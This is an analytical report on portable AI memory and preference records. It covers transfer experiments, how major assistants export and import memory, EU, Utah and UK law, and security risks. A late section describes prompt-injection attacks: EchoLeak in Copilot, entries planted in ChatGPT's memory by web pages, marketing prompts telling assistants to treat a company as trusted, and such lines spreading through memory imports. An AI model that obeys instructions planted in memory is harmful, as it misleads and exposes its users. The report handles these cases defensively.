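In the real test, Llama did 9.91 percentage points better with Qwen's notes, and Qwen did 13.28 points worse with Llama's. The most likely reason is that Qwen took better notes. In an earlier check, its notes had kept 85.6% of the necessary evidence, while Llama's had kept only 64.5%. The gain and the loss nearly cancel out, so an average over both directions would hide the loss from someone about to switch from Llama to Qwen.

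Facts in a fixed form, such as "Joan – allergic to – hazelnuts", moved almost perfectly, with a change of 0.04 percentage points. But a fixed form can hold only the kinds of fact its designers expected. It would suit Joan's allergy better than her wish for a quiet hotel when she travels for work.

Goyal and Ray also tried to repair the inherited notes. Working from the notes alone, they did not reach 90% of normal performance for any of the 48 histories, but with the original history they did so for 34 of the 48 in one direction. This is a good reason to export conversations as well as the memories an assistant has made from them, although it means keeping far more sensitive material. A record that Joan writes herself avoids the problem, since no model has filtered it.

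Tests of preferences, as opposed to facts, are more encouraging. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, trained a small model to summarize people's tastes, rewarding it when its summaries helped another model predict which of two items a person had chosen. The summaries improved results by 0.76% to 8.70%, depending on the task and the model that read them. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) also found that descriptions of users generally transferred well between models with more than 3 billion parameters, a threshold far below the size of today's leading assistants. GPT-4o mini could even use descriptions written by a much weaker model.

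In *MIGRO* (2026), memory built by a small Qwen model helped models from other families, which could also add to it. Each new model avoided the 740 rounds of processing needed to rebuild the memory.

Preferences stored as plain text are easier to move between models than those stored in a model-specific form. *Don't Start Over* (2026) deals with soft prompts, which are strings of numbers that steer one model towards a user's tastes. If the company changes the model, it has to retrain the soft prompts or build an adapter to convert them. PAM avoids this dependence by treating the text of a memory as the authoritative version, so a new service can recreate any numerical representation it needs for searching.

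### When personalisation makes answers worse

A wrong profile can be worse than none. When Gulaya deliberately paired people with unsuitable specifications, the average score was 0.25 points lower than with no information. Something similar could happen on a shared family account if an assistant mistakes the husband's tastes for Joan's.

Even the right profile can make an answer worse. Some of Gulaya's questions needed a plain fact, which a memory system had already found, but adding the specification sometimes led the model to discuss the person's character and miss the answer. Joan's record could cause the same problem if she asked for the opening hours of a steakhouse for a friend's birthday and the assistant recommended vegetarian restaurants. Selecting entries by task reduces this risk only if the selection is good.

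A profile can also make a model too confident. When the model had both the extracted facts and the specification, the share of answers in which it hedged or declined fell from 41.2% to 0.4%. Gulaya counts this as an improvement, and it often was, since more than three quarters of the individual answers about the nine lesser-known people got better. But an assistant about to spend Joan's money should sometimes admit that it doesn't know what she would want. The experiment scored a refusal below a wrong guess, so it can't show how often asking the person would have been better.

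### The adoption threshold with an AI assistant

In the original threshold model, a person needed more than 10 services worth $1 each to justify $10 of trouble, and a service needed more than 100,000 users to justify a $50,000 connection. Now suppose one assistant can use Joan's record for 15 kinds of task, each worth $1 to her. That assistant alone gives her $15 of benefit for $10 of trouble, so she doesn't have to wait for anyone else to join.

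Supporting the record also becomes easier for AI companies to justify. If support costs a company $500 and each user is still worth $0.50 to it, it needs more than 1,000 users instead of 100,000. A cost that low isn't absurd. The AI Disclosures Project's *Interoperable Agent Memory*, a funding proposal, describes a working prototype in which one engineer connected more than a dozen agent systems through MCP. If Joan pastes her record into the chat herself, the AI company doesn't have to do anything.

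Automating this is harder without the company's help. *Web Agent Memory Protocol* reports that browser extensions now share memory between chat sites by copying text from one page and inserting it into another, which works "only barely". These extensions may need repairs whenever a site changes its layout.

The larger difficulty is that most assistants already have their own memory, so Joan should count only what her record adds to it. If the assistant's memory alone gives her $12 of the $15, her record is worth $3.

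| Joan's situation | Added benefit | Trouble | Does she join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assistant with no memory | $15 | $10 | Yes |
| One assistant whose own memory supplies $12 | $3 | $10 | No |
| Four such assistants | $12 | $10 | Yes |
| One such assistant, which drafts the record for her to check | $3 | $2 | Yes |

These figures are invented, but they show which measurements matter. A user-owned record is most promising when people use several assistants or when it takes almost no effort to create. None of the experiments above measured how much such a record adds to an assistant's own memory for ordinary users. Maeda and colleagues compared their profiles with no data or with basic details. Gulaya came closest, because he added specifications to four commercial memory systems and found an average improvement for three of them, but his subjects were historical authors. A useful test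 would give a user-owned record to people who already rely on an assistant's memory, then measure whether they got better answers and were still updating the record after several months.

Zep thinks a portable memory "wallet" is flawed by design, for economic, behavioural, technical and security reasons. Zep sells memory software for AI agents, so it has an interest in companies keeping memory in software like its own. The threshold model supports part of Zep's economic case, since a wallet adds little when the built-in memory is good. It does not support the claim that the design has to fail, because the result depends on the number of assistants and the effort involved.

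Another assumption so far is that the assistant can do all 15 tasks by itself. Suppose instead that it can do only nine alone, such as drafting letters and planning menus, and that each of the other six needs the cooperation of a different firm. Even with an assistant that has no memory, Joan now gets $9 of benefit for $10 of trouble, so she has to wait until two of those firms join, which is still far easier than waiting for eleven.

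An assistant can act on some preferences without the shop's agreement. It can avoid hazelnuts by reading the ingredients on a grocer's website, much as Personal's Fill It completed forms that organisations had already put online. Other preferences require a promise from the shop, for example that the grocer won't record the user's allergy or share it with advertisers. A language model can pass on this request, but the grocer has to change its systems to honour it, which brings back the earlier obstacles of the $50,000 connection and the 100,000 users. P3P also depended on websites' cooperation.

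Retailers want information from AI assistants. The Agile Brand Guide's *Retail AI Council Launches Shopper Context Protocol Working Group* describes a plan to let customers take their relationship with a shop to any assistant they choose. Many retailers worry that they cannot see what shoppers tell their assistants, and they want to recognise loyal customers who arrive through one. That gives them a reason to read Joan's favourite brands, but not necessarily to obey her limits on how they use the information.

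The assistant's maker may also have mixed motives. In their paper on the intent layer, Liu and colleagues expect merchants to pay for a place in assistants' recommendations, which may include only one or two products. Joan can write "no sponsored suggestions" in her record, but the company that sells those suggestions may also run the harness, and so decide whether the model sees that line.

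## How AI companies and users handle memory so far

While researchers were designing shared preference records, the largest AI companies built memory into their own assistants. By late 2026 the assistants of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all kept information about their users, and several of these companies helped people import what a rival's assistant had stored about them. Joan can already move the record of her hazelnut allergy from one assistant to another, though she has to do most of the copying herself.

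### What the four companies keep

ChatGPT can draw on past chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, as well as facts the user has asked it to remember, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. The older version of memory keeps a list of separate facts, while the newer one continually updates a broader summary. ChatGPT may also use its memory to word a web search, for example by adding the user's diet to a search for restaurants.

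Anthropic designed Claude's memory mainly for work. Gemini remembers past chats and details that users save. With their permission, it can also use their Gmail, Photos and Search history, according to Google's *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026). Meta AI saves a detail when the user asks, or when it recognises one that seems relevant, and then displays a notice. Meta says it also tailors replies to a person's age, gender and location, and to the posts and ads they look at on Meta's other products. Much of this is observed data, which a list of remembered facts would not contain.

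| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What personalises replies | Chats, saved facts, standing instructions, files, connected apps | Chats, mainly about work | Chats and saved details; Gmail, Photos and Search history with permission | Chats, profile, location, activity on Meta's products |
| On by default | Yes outside the EU, as of June 2025 | Optional at launch for individuals, October 2025 | Yes | Saves some details automatically |
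| Export | Chat archive | Chat archive; memory as text | Chats, through Google's general download service | Archive in HTML or JSON, once or on a schedule |
| Import | None on OpenAI's memory page | Memory as pasted text | Memory as pasted text; chat archives up to 5 GB | Chat files |

Most of this table comes from the companies' own pages, which don't always state the default. The entry for ChatGPT comes from BGR, and the one for Claude from techyes' *Anthropic claude memory upgrades importing*. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* confirms that Gemini's memory is on by default. When Meta introduced memory in the United States and Canada, RetailWire reported that people could delete remembered details but could not opt out of Meta AI's use of data from across Meta's apps. Defaults strongly affected people's choices of gift cards and cookies, so most users will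 probably keep the setting they start with.

Deleting something takes more work. If Joan wants ChatGPT to forget her allergy, she may have to delete the saved memory, the chat where she mentioned it and any file that contains it, and disconnect any app that holds it. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up but leaves the original source in place. OpenAI also warns that the summary she can read may omit details and sources that memory can use.

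### Copying memory from one assistant to another

To move from ChatGPT to Claude, Joan pastes a prompt written by Anthropic into ChatGPT. The prompt instructs ChatGPT to list everything it has stored about her, including her instructions, personal details, projects and preferences, and to keep her own words where possible. She copies the answer into a box in Claude's settings. Claude then extracts the main facts and saves them as separate entries, which she can review. The programmer Simon Willison noted that the import feature "is a prompt" (Willison (2026)).

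Joan could lose information during both the export and the import. ChatGPT writes the list itself and may leave something out, even though the prompt tells it not to. Claude may then drop her hazelnut allergy. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* warns that personal details unrelated to work may not survive the import. She can add the allergy by hand, but only if she notices that it is missing. Anthropic still calls the import feature experimental.

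Google offers the same copy-and-paste method and also accepts whole chat archives. Joan would request her archive from ChatGPT, wait for a download link and upload the ZIP file to Gemini, where she could search her old conversations and continue them. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* says this can take up to a day. If she uploads a newer archive, Gemini adds the new conversations and overwrites the old copies. Android Authority notes that Gemini has no direct connection to the other chatbots, so users have to transfer the file themselves, as midata customers once did.

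When Google launched the tools in March 2026, it left out the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, though it has since added the United Kingdom. Article 20 did not require Google to accept chats from people in the EU.

Imported data also comes under the new company's rules. In April 2026, Google said in its instructions that it used imported chats to improve its services, including by training AI models. Bonggolto (2026) reported in *You can now keep your Gemini history without feeding Google’s training pipeline* that by November, users could save their Gemini history without letting Google train on it.

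Moving memories out of Claude works much like moving them in. Joan can ask Claude to write out its memories word for word and save the answer, or request a full export of her data. MemoryPlugin, which sells a memory product for people who use several assistants, says the export includes a separate file of memories. It has built a web page that turns this file into readable text, because Claude's settings have no button for copying all memories at once.

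### Who gains from easier switching

ChatGPT came first, and Android Authority thinks people tend to stay with the chatbot that has their memory and chat history. An example with invented figures shows why its rivals would want to make switching easier. Suppose 700 people use the leading assistant and 300 use a challenger, and 5% of each group switch to the other in a year. If easier transfers raise the rate to 10%, the challenger gains another 35 users and loses another 15, an additional net gain of 20. If only the challenger makes importing easy, it gains the extra 35 without losing the extra 15.

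The challenger can do this without the leader's cooperation, because the leader's model writes the list of memories when a user pastes in the prompt. The leader could train its model to refuse, but its users would notice, and many could still download their chats.

The companies' conduct mostly fits this reasoning. MacRumors' *Anthropic Adds Free Memory Feature and Import Tool to Lure ChatGPT Users* (2026) describes Anthropic's tool as an attempt to win customers from ChatGPT and Gemini. Google launched its own tools later that month, and Sanglaji explained that starting again with a new assistant can feel "daunting". Google promoted the tools again in November in *How to transfer your chat history into Gemini* (2026). *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that Meta now accepts chat files from other services too. OpenAI's memory page doesn't describe an import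 tool or a way to export memory, although ChatGPT users can download their chats, as the GDPR requires in Europe.

OpenAI does support sharing some other kinds of information. With Microsoft, NVIDIA and the note-taking company Notion, it backs Interoperable Context (2026, last updated 7 December), a public letter that calls for people to be able to take their documents, instructions and skills (reusable guides for particular tasks) from one AI agent to another. But the letter also says that "not all data needs to be interoperable", and that users and platforms may reasonably expect an agent to keep conversation histories, memories and personalisation private.

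One would expect this division from a company that already has the most users. Documents and instructions help OpenAI sell agents to businesses that don't want to be tied to one supplier, while memories help it keep its existing consumers. The privacy argument is also serious, because memories can include a person's health problems and worries. It would justify asking users before moving their memories, but it is a weaker reason for not offering a transfer to users who ask.

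### What ChatGPT saved about 80 people

ChatGPT saves most of its memories without the user asking it to. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) studied 80 users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had each had at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT. They had requested their data under the GDPR and donated it to researchers. The data from 65 of them contained saved memories, 2,050 in all, or about 32 per person.

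Only 84 of these memories (4%) followed an explicit request, which the researchers identified by searching for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget". The search would miss requests like "from now on, keep it short", so the true share is probably somewhat higher. Still, if ChatGPT had saved only what these people explicitly asked it to, they would have had just over one memory each on average, instead of 32. They might have asked more often if ChatGPT had not been saving things for them, but the result is a reason to doubt that people will write and maintain a preference record by hand.

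Dash and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to sort the memories by content. It labeled 28% of them as containing personal data, as the GDPR defines it, and 7% as containing data from the law's specially protected categories, mostly about health. Of the 65 people with memories, 35 had at least one in a protected category, although OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asks. These shares are rough, because when two researchers checked 100 memories by hand, the model's labels matched theirs only 73% of the time on average.

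Just over half the memories contained psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure when making career decisions. Most of these were probably less intimate, because nearly three quarters recorded a desire, which could be as ordinary as Joan's wish for short paragraphs. The researchers found that 84% of all memories directly reflected what the user had said. The other 16% had weaker support, and a user who imports the whole list into another assistant may also import any errors among them.

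### Reactions to what an assistant can infer

An assistant can also produce inferred data about its user. If Joan asks for help with an email requesting sick leave, a model can guess something about her health, her job and how she gets on with her manager. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that made such guesses from people's ChatGPT histories and traced each one back to the messages behind it. Eighteen regular users rated 215 of these inferences.

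On average, participants were more curious than upset, although most were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Some inferences were false or distorted. Others were accurate, but participants wanted to keep them hidden or saw no reason for the system to know. Some participants wanted wrong inferences corrected or removed, while others didn't mind an accurate one as long as they could restrict who used it.

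The 18 participants were generally comfortable with the AI company itself using these inferences, even if they described themselves as very concerned about privacy. They were much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps doing so. They had agreed to share their chat histories with researchers, so they may have been more relaxed than most people. The inferences also came from the researchers' tool, so OpenAI may hold different ones.

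If other users feel the same way, few will want a separate store just to keep information from the company that runs their assistant. A store that passes their preferences to many outside services could make them more uneasy, unless they trust its controls. But the difference between an AI company and an advertiser is shrinking. OpenAI began showing ads to some ChatGPT users in February 2026, and Monteiro and colleagues note that the company now uses the conversation to personalise ads.

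### How many people switch

Neither Google's launch announcement nor Anthropic's help page gives the number of people who have imported anything. The closest figure on editing is Dash and colleagues' count of 84 explicit requests, which includes any requests for ChatGPT to forget something. Their data doesn't show how often people edited memories in the settings.

Many people have at least tried another assistant. *How to Switch from ChatGPT to Claude Without Losing Your Memory* lists reasons for leaving ChatGPT in early 2026, including the new ads and the retirement of GPT-4o, which many users were attached to. Its author, Alara, founded MemoryPlugin and benefits when people switch. Politics also mattered. ITdaily's *Anthropic launches import tool to switch between AI platforms* recounts that Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over the use of its models, and the Pentagon turned to OpenAI.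 Claude reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps on 28 February, two days before MacRumors reported that free users could import their memories.

The order of events suggests that accumulated memory did not stop many people from trying Claude. It doesn't show that they left ChatGPT, since they could download a second app for free. People who had used ChatGPT for years may also have been less willing to move than those with little history to lose. By July, consumer technology sites were publishing instructions such as *Here's How To Switch From ChatGPT To Claude Without Losing Any Information* (Shanklin, 2026), so editors evidently thought enough readers wanted to take their memory with them.

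Using several assistants regularly is a different habit, and it matters more for a shared record. In the threshold example, a person whose assistants already had good memories needed four of them before a separate record was worth the trouble. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated at the end of 2025 that fewer than one in ten weekly ChatGPT users also visited another large company's assistant. That share may well have grown since, because rivals have improved and promoted their import tools. But if most people still use only one assistant, a shared record has few natural customers outside professions such as programming.

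### Instruction files for coding agents

Programmers already keep something close to a user-owned preference record. A coding agent, which writes and tests software for its user, looks for a text file in the project's folder before it starts work. Such a file might look like this:

```
# AGENTS.md
- Run all the tests before saying that a task is finished.
- Use British spelling in messages to users.
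- Never change anything in the "payments" folder without asking.
```

OpenAI and several other makers of coding tools introduced AGENTS.md as a common name for this file in August 2025. By December, more than 60,000 open-source projects were using it. The format requires no account, server or permission system. A programmer who switches agents can leave the file where it is, and the new agent will read it. Some agents also read a personal file that applies to all of a programmer's projects, which is even closer to Joan's record of preferences.

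Programmers write these files because an agent that lacks the information makes mistakes they then have to fix. Privacy can't explain why the files spread, because open-source projects publish them for anyone to read. The files also avoid the cold start problem, because each one is useful with a single agent and becomes more useful as other agents can read it, with no extra work by the programmer.

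The AI companies' incentives were also different in this market. Anthropic's Claude Code was already popular with programmers when OpenAI was trying to win them over. OpenAI promoted the shared file name, while Claude Code used its own, CLAUDE.md. Companies seem to favor common formats most in markets where they are behind. Programmers could easily get around the difference by copying the file and renaming it. That is much harder with a summary that a company keeps on its own servers and constantly rewrites.

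These files are weaker evidence for Joan than they first appear. Most describe a project rather than a person, and teams often share them. Programmers also work with text files all day and use version control, which records every change and lets them undo mistakes. Few people planning a dinner have a folder where an assistant would look for their diet.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a personal agent that applies the same approach to the rest of a person's life. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released the first version in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, and the user sends it messages through apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram. It can read files, send emails and browse the web. It keeps what it learns about the user in text files on that computer, which the user can open and edit. The user can also switch to another company's model and keep the memory.

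Many users gave OpenClaw far more than a list of preferences, including their local files and the passwords or keys to their online accounts, according to *A turning point for AI portability*, an essay from the Data Transfer Initiative (DTI). The essay calls this "a wildly insecure path" that people take anyway "because the value is there". Two years earlier, the same writer had predicted that the supply of data portability would exceed the demand, but now thinks the reverse could happen.

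This is good evidence that usefulness mattered more than privacy to these users. Someone whose main aim was to protect their data would hardly give an experimental program access to their email. Some may still have liked keeping the files on their own machine, but the agent normally has to send parts of them to a cloud model to work. The developers of personal data stores offered people control and hoped that useful services would follow, whereas OpenClaw's users got a program that could do errands for them, and control of the memory files came with it.

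It is less clear whether OpenClaw reached many people without technical skills. It collected more than 100,000 stars on GitHub within about three months, but mostly from programmers, and stars don't show that anyone still uses the software. Early users had to install it by typing commands. In March 2026 people queued outside the headquarters of the Chinese company Tencent in Shenzhen to have engineers install it for them. Interest had spread beyond programmers, but many of the people in the queue apparently could not set up the agent without help, and they may need help again when something breaks.

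DTI mentions a less risky way to give agents like OpenClaw a person's history. Fabric, a company that works with DTI, has released a free tool that runs on the user's computer and turns downloaded archives, such as ChatGPT conversations and Instagram stories, into background information for the agent. The agent can then use that information without logging in to the accounts it came from. People also wouldn't have to fill an empty record themselves, if they were willing to download the archives first.

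### Companies that sell memory

Independent memory companies have found paying customers mainly among developers. Mem0, one of the best known, had raised $24 million by October 2025, somewhat less than Personal had raised for its data vault. A company that makes a tutoring app, for example, might pay Mem0 to store what the app learns about each pupil instead of building its own memory system. Mem0 reported that developers' software sent it 186 million requests in the third quarter of 2025, up from 35 million in the first. The number of requests doesn't measure how many people's memories Mem0 holds.

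The tutoring company in this example, not its pupils, chooses Mem0 and decides what it keeps, just as OpenAI does for ChatGPT. Mem0 has also released OpenMemory, free software that stores memory on a person's own computer and shares it between AI tools through MCP. But Mem0's income comes from developers, who have no particular reason to let their users take the memory to a competitor. Mem0 started with customers who had a budget and an immediate problem, whereas Personal and digi.me spent years courting consumers before turning to organisations.

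Selling memory directly to consumers looks harder. Rewind, later called Limitless, charged people for a Mac app that recorded what appeared on their screens and stored the recordings on their own computers. Meta bought the company in December 2025 and ended the app's recording, so customers who held their own data lost the software that kept it up to date. MemoryPlugin still sells to individuals who use several assistants, which shows the market exists but not how large it is.

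These companies have to compete with memory that comes free with the assistant. Anthropic limited Claude's memory to paying customers until March 2026, when it opened the feature to everyone. Consumers might still pay for something no single provider offers, such as one memory that works in every assistant, but only if they use enough assistants to notice the difference.

### One move or a lasting record

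The import tools help Joan change assistants once. Afterwards, ChatGPT still has its memory of her unless she deletes it, and Claude has a copy that starts to change as soon as she uses Claude. If she tells Claude that she has stopped eating eggs, ChatGPT will keep suggesting omelettes. She now depends on Anthropic instead of OpenAI, because Anthropic holds the version she uses. If she had a lasting record of her own, she would have to make the correction only once.

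How much she gains from that depends on how she uses assistants. If she switches once every two years and moving her memory takes ten minutes, a record of her own would save her five minutes a year, which is hardly worth the effort of maintaining it. If she instead uses three assistants every week and changes one preference a month, she would have to repeat each change in the other two, 24 times a year in all, and would probably forget some. Good import tools therefore remove one of the main reasons for owning a record, the fear of starting again, but do little for people who use several assistants at once.

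Meta offers a step towards a lasting copy. Users can have their Meta AI data sent to an outside service on a schedule they choose, according to Meta's export instructions. It's unclear from the instructions whether the export includes the details that Meta AI has remembered. The data also goes only from Meta to the outside service, so if Joan corrected the outside copy, Meta AI would keep using its own version.

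## Legal rights and security risks in moving AI memory

AI companies built their import tools to win customers and could withdraw them at any time. Europeans also have legal rights to their data that don't depend on a company's goodwill. Lawmakers wrote those rights before assistants had memories, so the rights cover some kinds of memory better than others.

### Five entries from Joan's memory

Suppose Joan lives in the EU and her assistant has stored these five things:

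```
1. Allergic to hazelnuts.
2. (Transcript of a chat about a job interview)
3. Mostly uses the assistant after 11 pm.
4. Seems anxious about money.
5. Her friend Tom is getting divorced.
```

Joan told the assistant about her allergy, so she provided that data and Article 20 covers it. It is less clear whether Article 20 covers the transcript, because she typed the questions but a model wrote the replies. Riley (2025), in *We Need to Control Personal AI Data*, argues that people should also be able to move the replies, records of their activity, and any data a company got elsewhere to personalise its service. Riley, who runs the Data Transfer Initiative (DTI), is proposing what AI companies should do, not interpreting the GDPR. The question has little practical effect on chats, since ChatGPT's archive already includes both sides of the conversation.

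Under the regulators' broad reading of "provided", Article 20 would also cover a log of when Joan used the assistant. But the statement that she uses it "mostly after 11 pm" is a conclusion from that log, so a company could refuse to export it. She would lose little, because another assistant could draw the same conclusion from the log.

The right of access probably covers the guess about Joan's mood, though Article 20 doesn't. Lawyers have long disagreed about when an opinion about someone counts as that person's data. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice held that officials' legal analysis of a residence application was not itself the applicant's personal data. In 2017 it held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data. A note that Joan seems anxious is much closer to the examiner's comments.

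She can get the note only if the company kept it, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it did. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan explains that a chatbot's developer may log the hidden steps between a question and its answer, including the memories the software retrieved. A company that searched only its list of saved memories could miss a guess recorded in those logs.

The entry about Tom's divorce is the most awkward because Joan provided the information but it is mainly about him, and neither right may be used to harm other people's rights. Under the regulators' guidance on Article 20, people can generally take such information for their own use, but the new company should not use it for its own purposes, such as building a profile of Tom. Tom also has a right of access, but the company may have no way of knowing which Tom Joan meant.

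| Entry | Article 20: a copy she can reuse | Article 15: access | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | Yes | Yes | — |
| Chat transcript | Her messages, yes; the replies, uncertain | Yes, where it concerns her | Whether she "provided" the replies |
| Usage pattern | The log, probably; the conclusion, doubtful | Yes | Where observation ends and inference begins |
| Inferred mood | No | Probably, if stored | Whether an opinion is her data |
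| Friend's divorce | Probably, for her own use | Uncertain | Tom's rights, and whether the data concerns her |

The Article 20 column also assumes that the company relies on Joan's consent or a contract with her. In draft guidelines on how large platforms may combine data, the European Commission and EDPB (2025) cite a ruling that data use must be indispensable to a contract's main purpose, not "merely useful". An assistant can work without memory, so a company may struggle to justify memory by contract alone. Article 20 still applies if the company asks for consent, but not if it relies on its "legitimate interest", another legal ground under the GDPR, which leaves Joan with only the right of access.

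AI makes it harder for companies to use the old excuse that sending data directly to a competitor isn't technically feasible. The Data Transfer Initiative doubts that a company could still plausibly say so. Its paper *The path forward for AI personal data portability* adds that an AI service may be able to read almost any format without conversion software. A company could still object that a direct transfer would be insecure.

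The Digital Omnibus could make the right of access less useful for moving AI memory. If companies could refuse requests made for reasons unrelated to data protection, they might argue that switching assistants is one of those reasons.

### The Digital Markets Act and chatbots

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) would let Joan authorise a continuous connection to her data, but only for services that the European Commission has designated. By April 2026 the Commission had designated 23 services from seven companies, according to its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). The services include Google Search and WhatsApp, but no stand-alone chatbot. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the seven companies.

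Many respondents to the Commission's review wanted the law to cover AI, and the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, asked for chatbots to be designated. The Commission decided not to amend the law. *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes this as a choice to enforce existing duties instead of widening them. But the Commission said it would assess whether some AI services should count as virtual assistants, a category already in the law.

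The DMA defines a virtual assistant as software that handles requests and, on that basis, "provides access to other services or controls connected physical devices". *Regulating artificial intelligence*, an analysis by the law firm Hausfeld, notes that legislators had products such as Alexa and Siri in mind. A chatbot that only suggests a menu fits the definition poorly, but it would fit fairly well if it also ordered the ingredients. ICLE, an American think tank generally sceptical of such regulation, reports that scholars disagree about whether a broad interpretation is enough or the EU needs new legislation. The argument for designation should get stronger as more assistants act for their users.

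ChatGPT is large enough for designation, since its search function alone has 159.1 million users in the EU and the DMA's usual threshold is 45 million a month. But designation would not guarantee that people moved their memories. The Commission counts more than 40 companies, mostly small and medium-sized, that have used the DMA's portability tools, but it doesn't say how many people they serve. It also found that users and small businesses often don't know about the opportunities the law gives them.

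Since 2024 the Commission and OpenAI have treated ChatGPT as subject to a different EU law, the Digital Services Act, under its general rules for search engines. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which brought it under that law's strictest rules. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists the resulting duties as risk assessments, measures to reduce the risks, independent audits, data access and transparency reports. The data access is for regulators and researchers studying those risks, so it doesn't help Joan move her memory.

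### Utah, other American states and Britain

The *Utah Digital Choice Act* (2025) has required social media companies since 1 July 2026 to let users export their data and connect it continuously to other services. With a user's permission, another service can read the user's posts and be notified when the user adds something new. Companies must use an open technical standard with no licence fees, but they don't have to share their inferences about users.

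The law covers services where people create profiles, connect with each other and post content that others can see, so it covers Facebook but not a private conversation with ChatGPT. Utah's general privacy law separately lets consumers get a copy of their data and pass it to another company.

In March 2026, before the Digital Choice Act took effect, a state senator proposed replacing a bill under discussion, the Utah Legislature's *Data Sharing Amendments* (2026), with one that would have repealed the Act. The legislature amended the Act instead. From July 2027, companies must answer export requests within five business days and get other users' consent before including their data in someone's network of contacts. If the law applied to AI memory, a similar rule might require Tom's consent before Joan could transfer the entry about him.

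The amended text also makes clear that no company has to receive data. The state can fine a company up to $2,500 per violation, but the consumer protection division must enforce the law within its existing budget.

Several other states have considered similar social media laws, according to DTI. The Consumer Federation of America has a model bill for chatbots, called the People-First Chatbot Bill. Zweifel-Keegan reports that it addresses users' access to their own chat logs and the use of inferences for advertising. It has no legal force unless a state enacts it.

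Britain kept Article 20 in its own version of the GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also allows ministers to create "smart data" schemes, which extend the open banking approach to other industries and could require companies to send data to a firm the customer chooses. Ministers must first make regulations for the industry, so the Act alone gives Joan no new right against an AI company.

| Measure | Does it cover AI memory? | Export | Import | Continuous connection |
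|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 20, EU and UK | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Digital Markets Act, EU | Only for designated services | Yes | No | Yes |
| Digital Services Act, EU | No portability duty | No | No | No |
| Digital Choice Act, Utah | Apparently not | Yes | No | Yes |
| People-First Chatbot Bill, US | Proposed | Access to chat logs | — | — |
| Smart data powers, UK | Only after new regulations | Possible | No | Possible |

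No current law requires an AI assistant to import a user's memory from another assistant, though for now competition leads some to offer it. Requiring assistants to accept any memory file would also create a security risk, because a file could contain malicious instructions as well as memories.

### Instructions hidden in a memory

A language model receives facts and instructions in the same stream of text and can confuse them. New America gives the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot in which a prompt hidden in an email could make the assistant reveal private information from earlier conversations. Security researchers disclosed the flaw in June 2025. Microsoft fixed it and said no customers had been affected.

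Memory can make such an attack last longer. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page or document could plant an entry in ChatGPT's memory that influenced later chats. Some companies now try this for marketing. In February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers reported more than 50 prompts from 31 companies, many behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, designed to make assistants remember a company as a trusted source or recommend it. The count doesn't measure how often the prompts worked.

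A planted entry could spread when someone changes assistants. Anthropic's import prompt, which Willison reproduces, lists standing instructions such as "always do X" among the material to import, so Claude can't simply discard every instruction in the imported text. If a website has planted "always recommend this shop" in Joan's ChatGPT memory, that line could be imported into Claude along with her real preferences.

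Joan might notice the planted line when she reviews the list, but New America warns that attackers have also used invisible characters to manipulate AI agents. Sharing one record among several assistants would increase the damage, because the line would reach all of them. It would also make the damage easier to repair, because Joan would need to delete the line only once, provided none of the assistants had kept a copy.

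### A complete profile and broad permissions

A single record of someone's health, worries, work and spending is valuable to a thief. Criminals already target memory held by providers. In 2023 the security company Group-IB reported that criminals were trading ChatGPT login details stolen from more than 100,000 infected devices. Exporting a memory creates another copy to protect, and combining records from several assistants makes that copy more revealing.

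For some people, being searched is a greater danger than theft. Tech and Social Cohesion points out that someone in a conflict zone could reach a checkpoint carrying a readable record of everything they had told a chatbot. Deleting the chat app would not help if the exported file were still on the phone.

An agent can also expose data without anyone stealing it. New America describes an agent that infers a health problem from a calendar entry and passes it to an unrelated service. Encryption can't prevent this, because the agent has to read the information to use it.

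New America also argues that people often have to choose between giving an agent sweeping access and giving it none. It says MCP has no standard way to check an agent's identity or grant limited access. That criticism is partly out of date. Since 2025, the MCP specification has included a standard authorisation method for remote connections that can limit what an agent may do, but each server's developers decide how finely to divide the permissions.

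Suppose a shopping agent needs to know only Joan's diet, but she lets it read her whole record. The record also shows that her assistant will ask her before any purchase above 40 euros. If the agent works partly for the shop, it could offer her several baskets at 39 euros each. Joan could later revoke its access, but the shop would already know the limit.

### Selective Memory and storage on the user's device

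The simplest protection is to move less data. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group, has released Selective Memory, a free tool for removing sensitive material from an exported ChatGPT or Claude archive. It runs on the user's device and looks for words and patterns that suggest subjects such as health, money or location. The user decides which conversations to keep and what to black out, then saves a smaller file for the new assistant.

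This gives people a choice that the companies' import tools mostly lack, but they have to install the programming language Python and review conversations one by one. Reviewing 1,000 conversations at ten seconds each would take almost three hours. Keyword rules can also miss a message such as "I haven't felt like myself since the spring", which may reveal more about someone's health than the name of a medicine.

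People also disagree about what is sensitive. Tech and Social Cohesion notes that ethnicity, religion or attendance at a protest can be dangerous information in places such as Goma or Aleppo. Volunteers could add such categories because the tool's code is open, but most people would need someone else to do it for them. CDT calls the tool a demonstration meant to prompt AI companies to act, and it would be far more useful if those companies built it into their export pages.

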